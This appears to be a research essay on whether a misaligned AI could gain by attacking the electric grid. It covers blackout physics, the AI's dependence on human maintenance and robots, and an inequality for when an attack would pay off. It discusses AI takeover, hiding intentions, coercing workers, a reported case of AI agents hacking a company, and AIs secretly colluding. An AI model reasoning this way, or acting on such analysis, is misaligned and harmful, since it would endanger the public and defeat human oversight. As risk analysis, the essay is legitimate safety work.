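Cutting off many customers at once endangers everyone else's supply. Until power stations reduce their output, they produce more than the remaining customers use, and the surplus speeds up their generators and raises the frequency. Voltage also rises, because lines that carry less power lose less voltage, and equipment that raises the voltage on busy lines now pushes it too high.

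An accident in Northern Virginia showed this on a modest scale. On 10 July 2024, a device that protects against lightning failed on a transmission line, and the local voltage dipped for fractions of a second. The grid's protective equipment handled the fault correctly, but about 1,500 MW of demand dropped off the grid. NERC's *Incident Review* found that all of it came from data centers. The data centers' own equipment, not the utility, had switched them to backup power, as designed, and about 1,260 MW stayed off the grid for hours.

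The equation for falling frequency also works for lost demand, with the sign reversed. Suppose again that the interconnection has 500,000 MW of rotating machines, each storing enough energy for four seconds of full output. Just after the loss, the frequency rises at

$$\frac{df}{dt} = \frac{60 \times 1{,}500}{2 \times 4 \times 500{,}000} \approx 0.02 \text{ hertz per second}$$

At that rate, the frequency takes about two seconds to reach 60.047 hertz, the peak that NERC recorded. By then automatic controls were already cutting the generators' output, and the frequency returned to normal after about four minutes. Voltage reached 7% above normal, so operators had to switch off some of the equipment that supports it.

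Neither rise was dangerous, but NERC was concerned because the operators had not expected the event. Planners have long prepared for the sudden loss of a large power station, but had not prepared in the same way for losing 1,500 MW of customers at once.

The same area had a similar loss in February 2025 and a much larger one on 22 July 2026, after a mechanical failure on another line. Total demand on the grid that PJM operates there and in all or part of 12 other states fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW. Data centers drawing nearly 3,000 MW disconnected first, which raised the voltage and caused data centers drawing another 1,100 MW to disconnect. These two figures add up to more than the total drop, presumably because some sites were already reconnecting. PJM restored the balance within nine minutes and reported no significant effect on reliability.

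The second group is a problem for an attacker who wants to target a blackout, because those data centers disconnected in response to other customers disconnecting. If enough demand disappears, power stations can also disconnect to protect their equipment. If many do so together, the surplus of power turns into a shortage, the frequency falls below normal, and automatic relays start to cut off customers the attacker didn't target.

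Sudden drops in computing demand can therefore destabilize a grid by themselves. McLaughlin (2026) reports in *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* that federal and state regulators are studying how to manage these drops.

The Virginia events also affected data centers more than homes, which would be bad for an AI that depends on data centers. In July 2026, some homes in the area had flickering lights and noisy air conditioners, but the data centers were the customers that disconnected from the grid. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said that they are "too sensitive" and disconnect too early. An attack that disturbed the voltage over a wide area could therefore push the AI's data centers onto backup power before it blacked out many homes. Sites with batteries and diesel would keep computing, at least for a while, but the large AI campuses without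 them would probably stop.

Data centers may become less likely to disconnect during brief disturbances. Since August 2026, Texas has required large computing loads to stay connected through them, and PJM expects national standards to include such requirements in 2027. Shalin Savalia, an Amazon engineer who wrote the Power Magazine commentary in his own name, warns that some existing sites can't meet these requirements. He also says that so many data centers disconnect together because companies have copied the same designs from campus to campus.

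### Why cascades are hard to aim

An attacker could try to cause a large blackout by starting a cascade, but nobody can say reliably where a cascade will stop.

Part of the difficulty is the number of possible combinations of failures. Grid planners routinely check that the system can survive the loss of any one major component. In a network with 10,000 lines, that means 10,000 cases. The same network has about 50 million pairs of lines and more than 160 billion groups of three, and a large cascade can involve hundreds of failures. The result of each combination also depends on the weather, which stations are running, how much power each route is carrying and what is out for repair.

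Earlier damage to a grid can also affect how far a blackout spreads. On 24 November 2026, an attack on two transmission circuits cut off power across three Colombian departments. The country's grid operator said that the network's fragility after other recent attacks had contributed. The same attack on an intact network might have had a much smaller effect. It's not known whether the attackers expected to black out all three departments or only part of the area.

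Models of the grid are also poor. Preliminary research at Carnegie Mellon University found that assessments of the most likely threats to the grid are inconsistent because researchers build their simulations ad hoc and use datasets that contain errors. Planners often don't know how the protective equipment inside private data centers is set, so NERC has asked for those settings, and Texas planners use pessimistic assumptions when in doubt. The 1,500 MW loss in Virginia surprised the operators there even though they had lawful access to the best models of their own system.

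A capable AI could predict cascades better than today's planners, since it could run far more simulations and find errors in the data. But where a cascade stops depends partly on the settings of equipment owned by thousands of companies. Many of those settings are not in any central database, and some differ from the records. The AI also couldn't test the attack, even on a small scale, without risking detection.

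In the blackout of August 2003, most of New England kept its power, and so did parts of western New York near large hydroelectric plants. Automatic equipment had separated these areas from their collapsing neighbors, and the generators inside them happened to produce about as much as the remaining customers used. An AI's data centers in such an area would have kept their power, but the AI would have needed luck or a very good model of the grid to predict that.

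An AI with copies far away could accept a lot of uncertainty about where a blackout would stop. If it could keep running in Texas or Europe, it wouldn't need to predict the edge of a blackout in the eastern United States. The uncertainty is a much bigger problem for an AI that depends on one or two campuses in the same interconnection as its victims.

### How damage could come back to the attacker

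Even an AI with its own power plant would use much of the same equipment as the utilities it might attack, because private and public plants buy transformers, protective relays and control computers from many of the same manufacturers. A commentary from Carnegie Mellon University describes the hardware and software now going into the grid as part of a shared industrial base that also supports AI, and concludes that weaknesses in that base are not confined to the energy sector.

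On 19 August 2026, CISA warned that hackers were using AI-generated code to attack computing components common in water systems, power plants and chemical plants. AI Safety Newsletter's *AI is assisting cyberattacks* reports the warning, and also reports that Iranian hackers broke into a British power plant in July, causing it to shut down for four days. A weakness shared by many kinds of plant is useful for a large attack, but an AI that relies on private generation may have the same weakness in the equipment that keeps it running.

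Harmful software can also spread further than its makers intended. In 2017 the Russian military released a program called NotPetya against Ukraine. It spread to companies around the world and caused roughly $10 billion of damage. The Russian oil company Rosneft also reported being hit.

A cyberattack doesn't have to damage every computer it reaches. Stuxnet, a program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, reached tens of thousands of other computers and left nearly all of them unharmed. A careful attacker that knew its own equipment could presumably spare it. But Stuxnet's makers built it for one kind of installation, which they must have studied in great detail. An attack on a region's power supply would have to deal with thousands of installations that differ from one another.

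An attack on a grid can also cut power to a site the attacker wants to keep running. Russia has attacked Ukraine's power system throughout the war, and since March 2022 it has also held the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which needs outside electricity for its essential systems. UA.NEWS's *External power supply has been restored at the Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant* (2026) reports that on 8 November the plant lost all outside power for the 27th time since the start of the full-scale war, and the 16th time that year. The cause of that failure is unclear, so it doesn't prove that Russian attacks cut power to a Russian-held plant, but it does show how hard it is to keep one site supplied from a grid under attack. Emergency diesel generators powered the plant during the outage, which suggests that an AI with good backup power could keep running through a similar one.

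A private data center's generators may also be connected to the public grid when an attack starts. A site that can disconnect quickly might keep its own power, but if shared transformers or controls were damaged, it would still have to compete with everyone else for spare parts and repair crews.

### Scale and selectivity

The attacks in Ukraine and Venezuela were far smaller than the ones in most takeover stories. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, estimates in *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* (2026) that a cyberattack would have to leave about 100 million people without electricity for around seven days to cause $100 billion of economic damage in the United States. That is some 10,000 times the disruption caused by the worst known cyberattack on a grid.

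A rough calculation with the Ukrainian figures supports this. A week without power for 100 million people is about 17 billion person-hours. If the Ukrainian outage lasted six hours and each of the 225,000 customers was one person, it totaled about 1.4 million person-hours, or 12,000 times less. With two or three people per customer, the gap would still be a factor of about 5,000.

The damage figure is plausible too. It works out to about $140 per person per day, a bit more than half of what the US economy produces per person. An older scenario, published in 2015 by Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge, had a similar number of people without power but a wider range of losses. Insurance Journal's *Business Blackout* says that 93 million people across 15 states and Washington, D.C., lose power in that scenario, and that the cost could reach a trillion dollars. The scenario was an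 exercise for insurers and isn't evidence that anyone could carry out such an attack.

GovAI looked at attacks that physically damage important equipment and attacks that start a cascading blackout and then prolong it. It did not find that one narrow technical obstacle limits either kind. The main limit seems to be the organisation needed to apply many different skills to dozens or hundreds of targets. GovAI judges that attacks causing $10 billion of damage would be qualitatively easier.

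GovAI was studying people who misuse AI, so its conclusions only partly apply to a misaligned AI. GovAI thinks fear of retaliation restrains the most capable states outside an active conflict, but that fear might not restrain an AI in the same way. A shortage of skilled people would also matter less to an AI that could run thousands of copies of itself. However, GovAI's attackers can aim for damage alone because, unlike the AI, they don't need to keep any data centers running.

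That extra requirement probably makes a large attack much harder. Americans use about 1.4 kW of electricity each on average, counting offices and factories as well as homes, so a blackout of 100 million people removes around 140,000 MW of demand. That is more than PJM's entire load on the morning of the July 2026 event, and nearly 40 times what PJM lost. If that much demand disappeared while the power stations kept running, the frequency would rise by about 2 hertz per second in the example above, and the rest of the interconnection would probably fail too. To prevent that, the attacker would also have to remove a similar amount of generation at almost the same moment, and the remaining lines would have to be able to carry the new flows.

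The more users an attacker blacks out, the harder it seems to be to spare the others. This is an inference from grid physics and a few small cases, and no experiment or past attack has tested it. An attacker can keep a blackout within chosen limits by cutting off a few local networks, if doing so barely affects the rest of the grid. To black out a third of a country, it has to either start a cascade, without being able to choose where the cascade stops, or coordinate a very large number of local cuts while keeping supply and demand balanced for everyone else.

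A targeting mistake would hurt the AI more in a longer blackout. The Ukrainian blackout lasted hours, and ordinary backup power could keep a data center running that long if the attack cut off its supply. In a week-long blackout, the data center would probably run out of diesel before the grid came back.

The tension is weaker for an AI that needs little electricity or has it in several places. An AI that could run on one server and a farm-sized fuel tank wouldn't need a selective attack, and one with large data centers on another continent could accept a blackout across all of North America. The tension is strongest for an AI that needs a frontier data center campus in the same interconnection as the people it wants to disable. Such an AI could cause a small blackout with a fair chance of sparing itself, but a national one would risk its own power supply.

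## Who would keep the power stations and lines working?

For now, people would have to keep the power stations and lines working. Some power stations could run for days or weeks with nobody inside, but a large grid would probably fail within about a day if nobody were controlling it. An AI might take over much of the control-room work, which consists of reading data and giving instructions. But replacing a failed transformer or clearing a fallen tree is physical work. An AI that needed the grid would need either robots that can do this work or living people willing to do it.

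### The argument that killing everyone would doom the AI

AI Impacts discusses this in its essay *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, where TAI means transformative AI, or AI powerful enough to change society as much as the industrial revolution did. The essay says that power stations need people to run them and contain countless parts that can break. Somebody has to replace each broken part, and somebody else has to manufacture the replacement.

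Chips also wear out. The essay gives GPUs, the processors that run most AI, a lifetime of about five to seven years. Making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains in the world, with only a few important companies at each step. Much of the skill is tacit knowledge, which engineers carry in their heads and pass on by working together, and other organizations have found it hard to copy. An AI that killed these engineers would lose their knowledge as well as their labor.

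One of the four objections AI Impacts considers is that the AI could work out the missing skills for itself. AI Impacts replies that the AI couldn't be confident of this without trying, so if it killed everyone first, it would be risking its future on skills it had never used. Robots with hands as good as ours wouldn't be enough, because most people have such hands and still can't do most skilled jobs.

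The AI could practise beforehand, but AI Impacts thinks people would notice. An AI that is making semiconductors or maintaining its own electric grid seems much easier to discover than one that is lying about its goals.

Alternatively, the AI could enslave or persuade the skilled workers until it had learned what they know. This would require the cooperation of all the relevant people around the world, which AI Impacts considers much harder than winning over a small group chosen by the AI.

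The remaining objection is that the AI might not care about surviving. AI Impacts answers that the usual reason for expecting an AI to kill everyone is that it has long-term goals, which it would have to survive to pursue. It concedes that some human killers kill themselves along with their victims.

A commenter on the essay agreed that an AI would need a world fit for humans for more than zero days, but thought the interesting question was how many. The commenter argued that the essay couldn't answer this because AI Impacts had never tried to think from the AI's perspective, and that anyone who really wanted to solve the AI's problems would have noticed obvious partial solutions to many of them.

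This objection is fair, especially against the claim about practising, because an AI doesn't have to practise in secret if people are training it to do the work. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes that forecasters track the date when AI systems could survive and multiply without any people. Cotra expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to race to automate their work as soon as AI can handle every step of its own production, because automation would be faster and cheaper. An AI could then learn to maintain a power plant openly, in training that would look like ordinary business.

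RAND reached a similar conclusion about human labor in 2025. Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who proposed the study, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team examined whether an AI could kill every human being through nuclear war, pathogens or climate change. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. Nuclear weapons fell short even in the worst case, but the team could not rule out engineered pathogens or the mass production of very powerful greenhouse gases. They found four things that an AI would need:

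- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to carry on without people to support it

Vermeer says that an AI that lacked even one of the four would fail. The last one matters because society would start to collapse while many people were still alive, and the AI would then have to find the survivors in isolated places. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND report's judgment that by this stage the infrastructure that AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

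But RAND was studying extinction, and an AI could take power without killing everyone. Conquerors usually leave most of a population alive, and whoever controls a country can order its line crews to work. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control while still relying on people for important physical tasks. The work by AI Impacts and RAND is therefore good evidence that an AI would need robots before it killed everyone, but it doesn't show that an AI would need them before it took over.

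### Could the existing equipment last long enough?

In online debates about AI risk, critics of this argument reply that the machines would keep running much longer than its proponents assume. They say that nuclear and hydroelectric plants can run unattended for weeks or months, and that solar panels last far longer. Without people, most of the demand for electricity would disappear. The AI could also stockpile energy in advance or build its own power plants, which its economic value would easily justify. It would inherit all the world's chips, including millions still in warehouses. Above all, it would need only one working site from which to rebuild. The critics think this plan could work, though they don't think an AI would choose it if it had a better one.

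Other people in the same debates disagreed about how long the AI would have. One expected the grid to collapse within days and the generators the AI relied on to break down within weeks or months. Another accepted that the power might last for months, but argued that an AI would need at least a data center, a power plant, a robot factory and a few dozen robots as capable as people. This participant thought an AI might easily acquire all this once it was part of the economy, but that it would be much harder without capable robots, and doubted that even 10,000 of the robots then available could keep an AI going for more than a few years and eventually make new chips.

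The disagreement about chips matters less than it seems, because the AI could run out of electricity years before it ran out of chips. If chips fail at a steady rate and last $T$ years on average, the share still working after $t$ years is $e^{-t/T}$. Suppose that an AI starts with about 40,000 copies on a 1 GW campus and that $T$ is six years, in line with AI Impacts' figure. If it can move working chips between servers, it will have enough for about 7,500 copies after ten years and 1,400 after twenty. Real chips may wear out at more similar ages, which would make the drop sharper. But companies often retire working chips because newer ones do more work for the same electricity, so an estimate of five to seven years may be too low.

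Some critics add that an AI able to kill everyone would probably be improving its own software very quickly, so it might need the existing infrastructure for only a few months before it could design good robots or microscopic machines that build things. But if the grid failed and left the AI with only a few working servers, it would lose most of its ability to do research while it still needed to design those machines.

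In one thought experiment from these debates, an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann runs on a chip attached to a solar panel and remotely controls two robots. The robots scavenge another chip and panel to run a second copy of the AI, and build a third robot from other scrap. The participant who had expected the grid to collapse within days conceded that, because this AI had never needed the grid, it could rebuild industry, though slowly and painfully.

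Electricity is easy to supply at a small scale. In a desert, a 10 kW server with eight H100 chips would need 40 kW of solar panels, or about 100 ordinary ones. It would also need 140 kilowatt-hours of batteries to get through a 14-hour night, about as much as two electric cars hold, and more for cloudy weather. Somebody would have to rewire the panels first, since most home solar systems shut off during a grid outage to protect people repairing the lines. It would be harder to get a pair of robots that can do an electrician's work without anyone to rescue them when they get stuck.

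### How long can a power station run by itself?

*When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*, a question-and-answer column published in The Straight Dope in about 2004, estimates how long each main type of power plant would keep running. Una wrote it in reply to a reader worried about zombies, but treated the engineering seriously and consulted other specialists. Una had also spent many months in power plant control rooms around the world. The estimates are still one person's judgment rather than test results.

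| Type of plant | If everyone leaves suddenly | If operators prepare and some staff remain |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | many shut down within 12 to 18 hours | 45 to 60 days on stored coal, or six months and more at reduced output |
| Natural gas | one to three days, or less if the pipeline loses power | vulnerable, because people have to keep the wells and pipelines working |
| Nuclear | perhaps a few days to a week | perhaps a year or more, until the reactor needs fuel |
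| Hydroelectric | days or weeks | until an essential part fails or wears out |

Coal plants need the most attention. Bulldozers push the coal onto conveyors, which carry it to bunkers inside the plant, and a full bunker lasts from 8 hours to a little over a day. Una also found that an operator at a typical coal plant has to respond to an alarm every one to three hours. Gas turbines are simpler to run. At one plant where Una worked, they ran unattended for three days at a time, except when an operator turned the output down at night and back up in the morning.

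Coal supplied just over half of American electricity when Una was writing and now supplies less than a fifth, while gas supplies about two-fifths. The grid therefore has fewer plants that need constant attention and more that depend on pipelines. Una's experts thought most pipelines would keep their pressure for one to three days without people, or less if equipment along them lost power.

Una's figure for nuclear plants is much lower than the weeks or months some of the critics expect. A typical American reactor can go about 500 days between refuelings, but having enough fuel doesn't mean it can run without an operator. Canadian reactors have less fuel in reserve because their operators replace some of it almost daily while the reactor runs. Without this, the reactors would start losing power within a week or so.

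There is little direct evidence about how reactors run unattended because the rules forbid it. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Notice No. 95-23*, a senior operator must be in the control room whenever a reactor is running, and another licensed operator must be at the controls. Before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the commission allowed the senior operator to be elsewhere at the plant or on call. Newer US rules in the eCFR, the online federal code, cover reactors that rely on their design rather than on operators to limit an accident. Even these reactors must have enough staff to monitor them continually.

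An AI wouldn't have to obey these rules, and automatic systems control modern reactors well in steady operation. But most American reactors shut down automatically if they lose their connection to the grid. Their fuel stays hot for a long time afterward, so the pumps that cool it still need power, and the emergency generators usually have about a week's supply of diesel. A data center next to a nuclear plant would therefore probably lose power if the grid failed, unless engineers had changed the plant's design beforehand.

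Hydroelectric plants fit the critics' claim best. They have few controls, and the water behind the dam can last for weeks or months. Many already run with little or no staff on site. In the early 2000s, NS Energy reported that the US Army Corps of Engineers was considering running six plants on the Missouri River from a central location outside normal working hours. All six had staff around the clock at the time, but engineers were running plants elsewhere remotely. Water Power Magazine's *Beyond automation* describes generators that an operator can control from a distant computer, from the plant's control room, or by hand at the machine.

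Remote control lets fewer people operate a dam, but it doesn't reduce the number needed to repair it. According to Power Technology, more than 100 electricians, mechanics, engineers and other staff normally worked at Hoover Dam before the 2020 pandemic. The manager then had to cut the maintenance staff by half, and the plant kept running. Valve World Americas describes technicians there constantly replacing valves, pipes, hoses and larger parts.

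They also have to deal with quagga mussels, an invasive species that grows inside pipes. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Quagga Mussels on the Lower Colorado River* reports that inspectors in 2007 and 2008 found mussels in some of the small pipes that carry cooling water to Hoover's generators, but the mussels had not yet affected power output. A television documentary estimated that they would clog the pipes and stop the dam about two years after people disappeared. That is possible, but the dam might lose its connection to customers long before then.

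Poor maintenance at a hydroelectric plant usually leads to more breakdowns over several years. *Federal Power* (1999), a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO) on reduced maintenance at federal hydroelectric plants, found that they were generally less reliable than plants with other owners. The federal plants still generated electricity, so an AI that controlled a dam might do without maintenance workers for months, and perhaps for a year or two, if it was prepared to lose one generator after another.

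### A running plant is not a working grid

Even if many plants could run for days, Una expects the North American grid to fail much sooner. If everyone left suddenly, there would be scattered blackouts within four to six hours, and much of the system would be unstable within twelve. Within a day, most of the United States and Canada would have no power, apart from a few areas near hydroelectric plants. Una would be surprised if more than a few sites were still supplying electricity after a week.

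The difference comes from the need to keep supply and demand in balance. Generators do part of this automatically. When the frequency falls, a device called a governor opens the valves and the machine produces more. A common setting is a droop of 5%, meaning that the frequency would have to fall by 5% to take a generator from zero to full output. If every generator has this setting and some capacity to spare, the frequency settles below its normal value by

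$$\Delta f = R f_0 \frac{D}{S}$$

where $R$ is the droop, $f_0$ is the normal frequency, $D$ is the demand beyond what the operators planned for, and $S$ is the combined rating of the generators. On a hot day, demand can easily rise by 20% of $S$ between dawn and late afternoon. If nobody starts any more plants, a 60-hertz grid will settle 0.6 hertz too low, at 59.4 hertz, low enough for some relays to start disconnecting customers. This is an optimistic result, because many generators respond less strongly and the plants already running seldom have that much spare capacity.

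Operators prevent this by deciding hours ahead which plants to start. Software helps them decide and adjusts the output of running plants every few seconds, but people still deal with failures it wasn't designed to handle. Without operators, the relays would cut off some customers in the afternoon, which would balance the grid for the rest. At night, demand would fall with no plants scheduled to stop, and generators would start to disconnect because of the surplus. Una's guess of 24 hours is about the length of one such cycle.

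A fall in demand would therefore help the AI less than the critics suggest. It would save fuel, which matters over weeks, but in the first hours it would be another imbalance to correct, and a large one if offices and factories across a country stopped at about the same time.

An AI could do much of this balancing itself if it controlled the right computers. Some of the critics make this point, and expect an AI to shut down most of the grid in an orderly way and keep the part it needs, rather than let everything crash. Una says human operators would do something similar if they had enough warning. They would divide the grid into islands, each with its own power plants, so that a failure in one didn't bring down the others. They would also stop supplying whole districts and switch off the less important alarms that can shut down a plant. Una thinks some plants could then run for months.

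The islands that survived the August 2003 blackout show how much of this can happen without people. The largest, in western New York, supplied almost 6,000 MW, and operators later used it to restart other parts of the grid. Una says that it would not have formed without human intervention. That seems too strong, since automatic equipment made the separation, but people had to keep the island stable afterwards and connect other areas to it. An AI could give the instructions for that work too. It couldn't drive the bulldozers at coal plants or free a stuck switch at a substation, so an island that it ran alone would probably have to use water, sunlight or wind.

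### Repair crews

After an attack on the grid, repair crews would want to restore the power for their own sake. Around 120,000 people in the United States install and repair power lines. Others test the protective equipment, operate the switches or keep trees away from the wires. Tree cutting matters too, because the blackout of 2003 began when power lines in Ohio sagged into trees that had grown too tall.

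An AI that caused a blackout and then waited for the power to return would rely on all of these people to restore it. Repairing physical damage would take them much longer than restarting an undamaged grid. After Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico in September 2017, crews took about 11 months to reconnect the last customers. The island's grid was already in poor condition, and workers and materials had to arrive by sea or air, but they could come from the mainland United States, where the grid was still working.

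When a hurricane blacks out a few states, utilities there borrow thousands of workers from other states. If an attack cut power to a third of the United States, neighboring utilities would have fewer crews to send because they would have their own customers to reconnect. Moving large transformers would be a particular problem, since some weigh several hundred tons and have to travel on special rail cars, which need a working railway and experienced people to load them.

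The crews also live in the places that have lost power. They need diesel for their trucks, working telephones, food and clean water, and they may not come to work if their families lack these things. Crews will therefore repair the grid more slowly the more a blackout hurts people. An AI that wanted only a short disruption could perhaps count on the crews to restore power, but one that wanted society to collapse would need another source of power that would last through the collapse.

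Even if the crews came to work, they would be repairing the grid for hospitals, homes and water pumps. If they knew the AI had caused the blackout, it would have to threaten or deceive them, or offer them something, to get its data centers reconnected. It would be in a weaker position than an ordinary employer, because it could not easily check what a crew was doing at a substation where the cameras and telephones had no power.

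### When could robots do the work?

In 2026 Asterisk published a debate about this between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee. Cotra works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and Lee is a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, and she writes in her own essay that it might exist within five. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, with a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

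They are forecasting something much harder than keeping a data center running through a blackout. The self-sufficient systems Cotra has in mind would have to keep multiplying indefinitely. At first they might make their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Eventually they would have to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch chips, and build more data centers and power plants. An AI that only had to keep one site running for a year would need far less, and could probably manage it earlier than either forecast implies.

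Much of the disagreement is about robots. Companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but they aren't very useful yet. Cotra thinks this is mainly because their software isn't good enough. If so, better AI could make existing bodies useful quite quickly. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. Human hands have many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force, and a human body can work for decades. He describes a prototype robot that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days.

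Lee also cites small delivery robots he saw while reporting six years before the debate. They worked well on the pavements of a university campus and seemed ready to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot, but the robots still aren't everywhere, and he can't say exactly why. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid prototype with all the necessary abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable robots.

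Lee and Cotra also disagree about tacit knowledge. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this kind of knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could learn the rest by reading and by trial and error.

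Her reply seems stronger for chip factories than for power grids. A chip factory is one building that makes extremely valuable products, so its owner can afford to automate unusual tasks. A grid's equipment is spread over thousands of miles, and much of it is decades old. A mistake in a chip factory usually ruins some wafers, while a mistake on a high-voltage line can destroy the robot that made it. An AI learning by trial and error would also have less time if it was practising on the grid that powered it.

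Cotra acknowledges that if people were still building and maintaining the power plants themselves and then suddenly died, even a very capable AI might struggle to deploy robots in time to save the grid. She doubts that people would keep doing this work for long once robots could do it, because she expects the AI industry to adopt such automation within a couple of years of its becoming possible. But electric utilities are more cautious than AI companies and have to answer to regulators, so the grid might take longer to automate.

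Both think that an AI could rely on unskilled workers instead of experienced engineers long before it could do without people entirely. The workers would wear cameras and earpieces so that the AI could watch what they were doing and tell them what to do next. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything at a reasonable cost, although he hopes nobody would put up with it.

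Cotra and Lee disagree about how many workers it would take. Cotra asks whether a few thousand might be enough if millions of robots did most of the physical work. Lee thinks it would take far more, and at one point says tens of millions, though he isn't sure of the figure. Even if robots did 99% of every job, someone would have to be near each site to do the rest, whether at a mine in Chile or at a pole with a broken cable. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. She would like researchers to map the whole chain of production, including the power plants, and track how the number changes.

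These figures are for an AI population supported by a whole economy. Keeping a single site running for a few years might take far fewer people. Hoover Dam normally has a staff of a little over 100 and has produced about 400 MW on average in recent dry years, enough for about 16,000 copies of an AI running on eight chips each. The data center and the line supplying it would also need technicians, the equipment would need spare parts, and all the workers would need food and medicine. The total might be a few thousand people, but that is only a guess, and the site would decline as the spare parts ran out. Cotra told Asterisk that takeover becomes a different kind of problem once an AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, because it might be able to coerce that many or find that many willing to help.

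## When would an attack leave the AI better off?

An attack on the grid would leave a misaligned AI better off only if it did more for the AI's goals than the best alternative, which will often be to keep working and attract no attention. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* that the classic arguments for AI risk rely heavily on an AI that could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. An AI with a substantial chance of failing, such as one that runs on the grid it might attack, would have to consider how bad failure would be and how much it would gain over its best peaceful option.

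### Gains and losses from a blackout

A blackout would slow efforts to shut down a widespread AI. Officials would have to work out what was happening, agree on a response and get instructions to many data center operators, all of which takes longer when telephones and internet connections are failing. Even a few days' delay could help an AI that had something else to finish. But governments and armed forces have some of the best backup power, so a blackout would delay the people most likely to act against the AI less than it delayed everyone else.

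An attack could also stop rival AIs, especially those on large campuses without diesel generators. The AI would gain from this only if it kept more of its own computers running than its rivals did, and a short blackout wouldn't set a rival's training back far. In the AI 2027 scenario, the leading American and Chinese AIs have different misaligned goals, but they negotiate with each other. They persuade both governments to replace them with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which secretly serves a compromise between the two AIs' goals.

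A blackout might also provide cover for other actions. In *What’s an example of how ASI takeover could occur?*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about AI takeover for many years, expects an artificial superintelligence (ASI) to avoid worrying anyone until it is confident that a first strike would succeed. If the system did anything visible before then, MIRI thinks it would probably be to sow chaos or distract important people. A blackout that looked like an accident, or like another country's work, would fit that description. But it would also cut off many of the networks, laboratories and delivery services that the AI might need for whatever it was trying to hide.

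The most immediate drawback of an attack is exposure. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then investigated how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. Cotra, who co-wrote their report, discusses it in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*, which is introduced with the line "This might be the clearest warning shot we ever get." If an attack on one company's computers led to an outside investigation, a blackout affecting millions of people would presumably lead to a much larger one, and to retaliation against any AI that people suspected, including some that had nothing to do with it.

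An AI would also lose income. One participant in an online debate imagined a self-interested AI that runs unnoticed in the cloud, earns money from remote work or fraud, and pays its own server bills. A long blackout would take away its customers, and perhaps its access to a working bank. Chip deliveries would also slow or stop, and the AI would lose the use of some of its hardware, at least until the power returned.

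The loss of human labor is harder to quantify. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) represents it with $\theta$, the fraction of its output that an AI could still produce if people stopped supplying labor, institutions and infrastructure. $\theta$ ranges from 0 for a fully dependent AI to 1 for a fully independent one. If $\theta$ were 0.2, an AI that lost all human cooperation would lose 80% of its output, however capable it was. Today, $\theta$ is probably close to zero for any period longer than a few weeks.

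### A simple comparison

These gains and losses can go into one inequality. An attack is the better choice if

$$s \times r \times m > w$$

where

- $s$ is the chance that the attack disables opposition, so that neither people nor rival AIs can stop the AI for as long as it needs
- $r$ is the chance that the AI's own electricity supply then holds
- $m$ is the chance that upkeep continues after that, whether robots or people do the work, until the AI can maintain itself indefinitely
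- $w$ is the chance that the AI reaches the same goal if it doesn't attack now, either by attacking later or by gaining power without any attack.

Nobody has measured any of these chances, and the numbers in the table are invented.

| Situation | $s$ | $r$ | $m$ | Attack now | Wait ($w$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People still do nearly all the upkeep | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.3 |
| Robots can do most of it | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.3 |
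| People still do it, but they have discovered the AI | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

While people do the upkeep, an attack would be a serious mistake for the AI, because waiting is more than seven times as likely to succeed. If the AI had enough robots to raise $m$ above 0.75, and $s$ and $r$ kept their values from the table, attacking would become the better choice. But this assumes $w$ stays at 0.3, and an AI with that many robots would probably have better peaceful options too. If $w$ rose above 0.4, no improvement in upkeep would make this attack worthwhile.

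Once the AI has been discovered, an attack becomes attractive even though it is no more likely to work than before. The AI would fail 96% of the time if it attacked, compared with 98% if it waited. People would suffer the blackout whether or not the attack worked. The AI's dependence on the grid therefore protects them much less once the AI expects to lose everything.

### What the comparison leaves out

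Multiplying the three chances is correct only if each one is the chance of success given that the earlier steps succeeded. Estimating them separately can make the product badly wrong, since all three depend partly on how capable the AI is. Suppose an AI is equally likely to be very skilled, with a 0.9 chance at each step, or unskilled, with a 0.1 chance at each. The average chance at each step is 0.5, and multiplying the three averages gives 0.125. The true chance of success is about 0.365, because a skilled AI usually gets through all three steps.

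A larger blackout would disable more opposition, but it would be harder to aim and do more harm to the people who repair the grid. A national blackout with $s$ at 0.8, $r$ at 0.3 and $m$ at 0.1 would succeed 2.4% of the time. A local one might have much higher values of $r$ and $m$ but disable hardly anyone.

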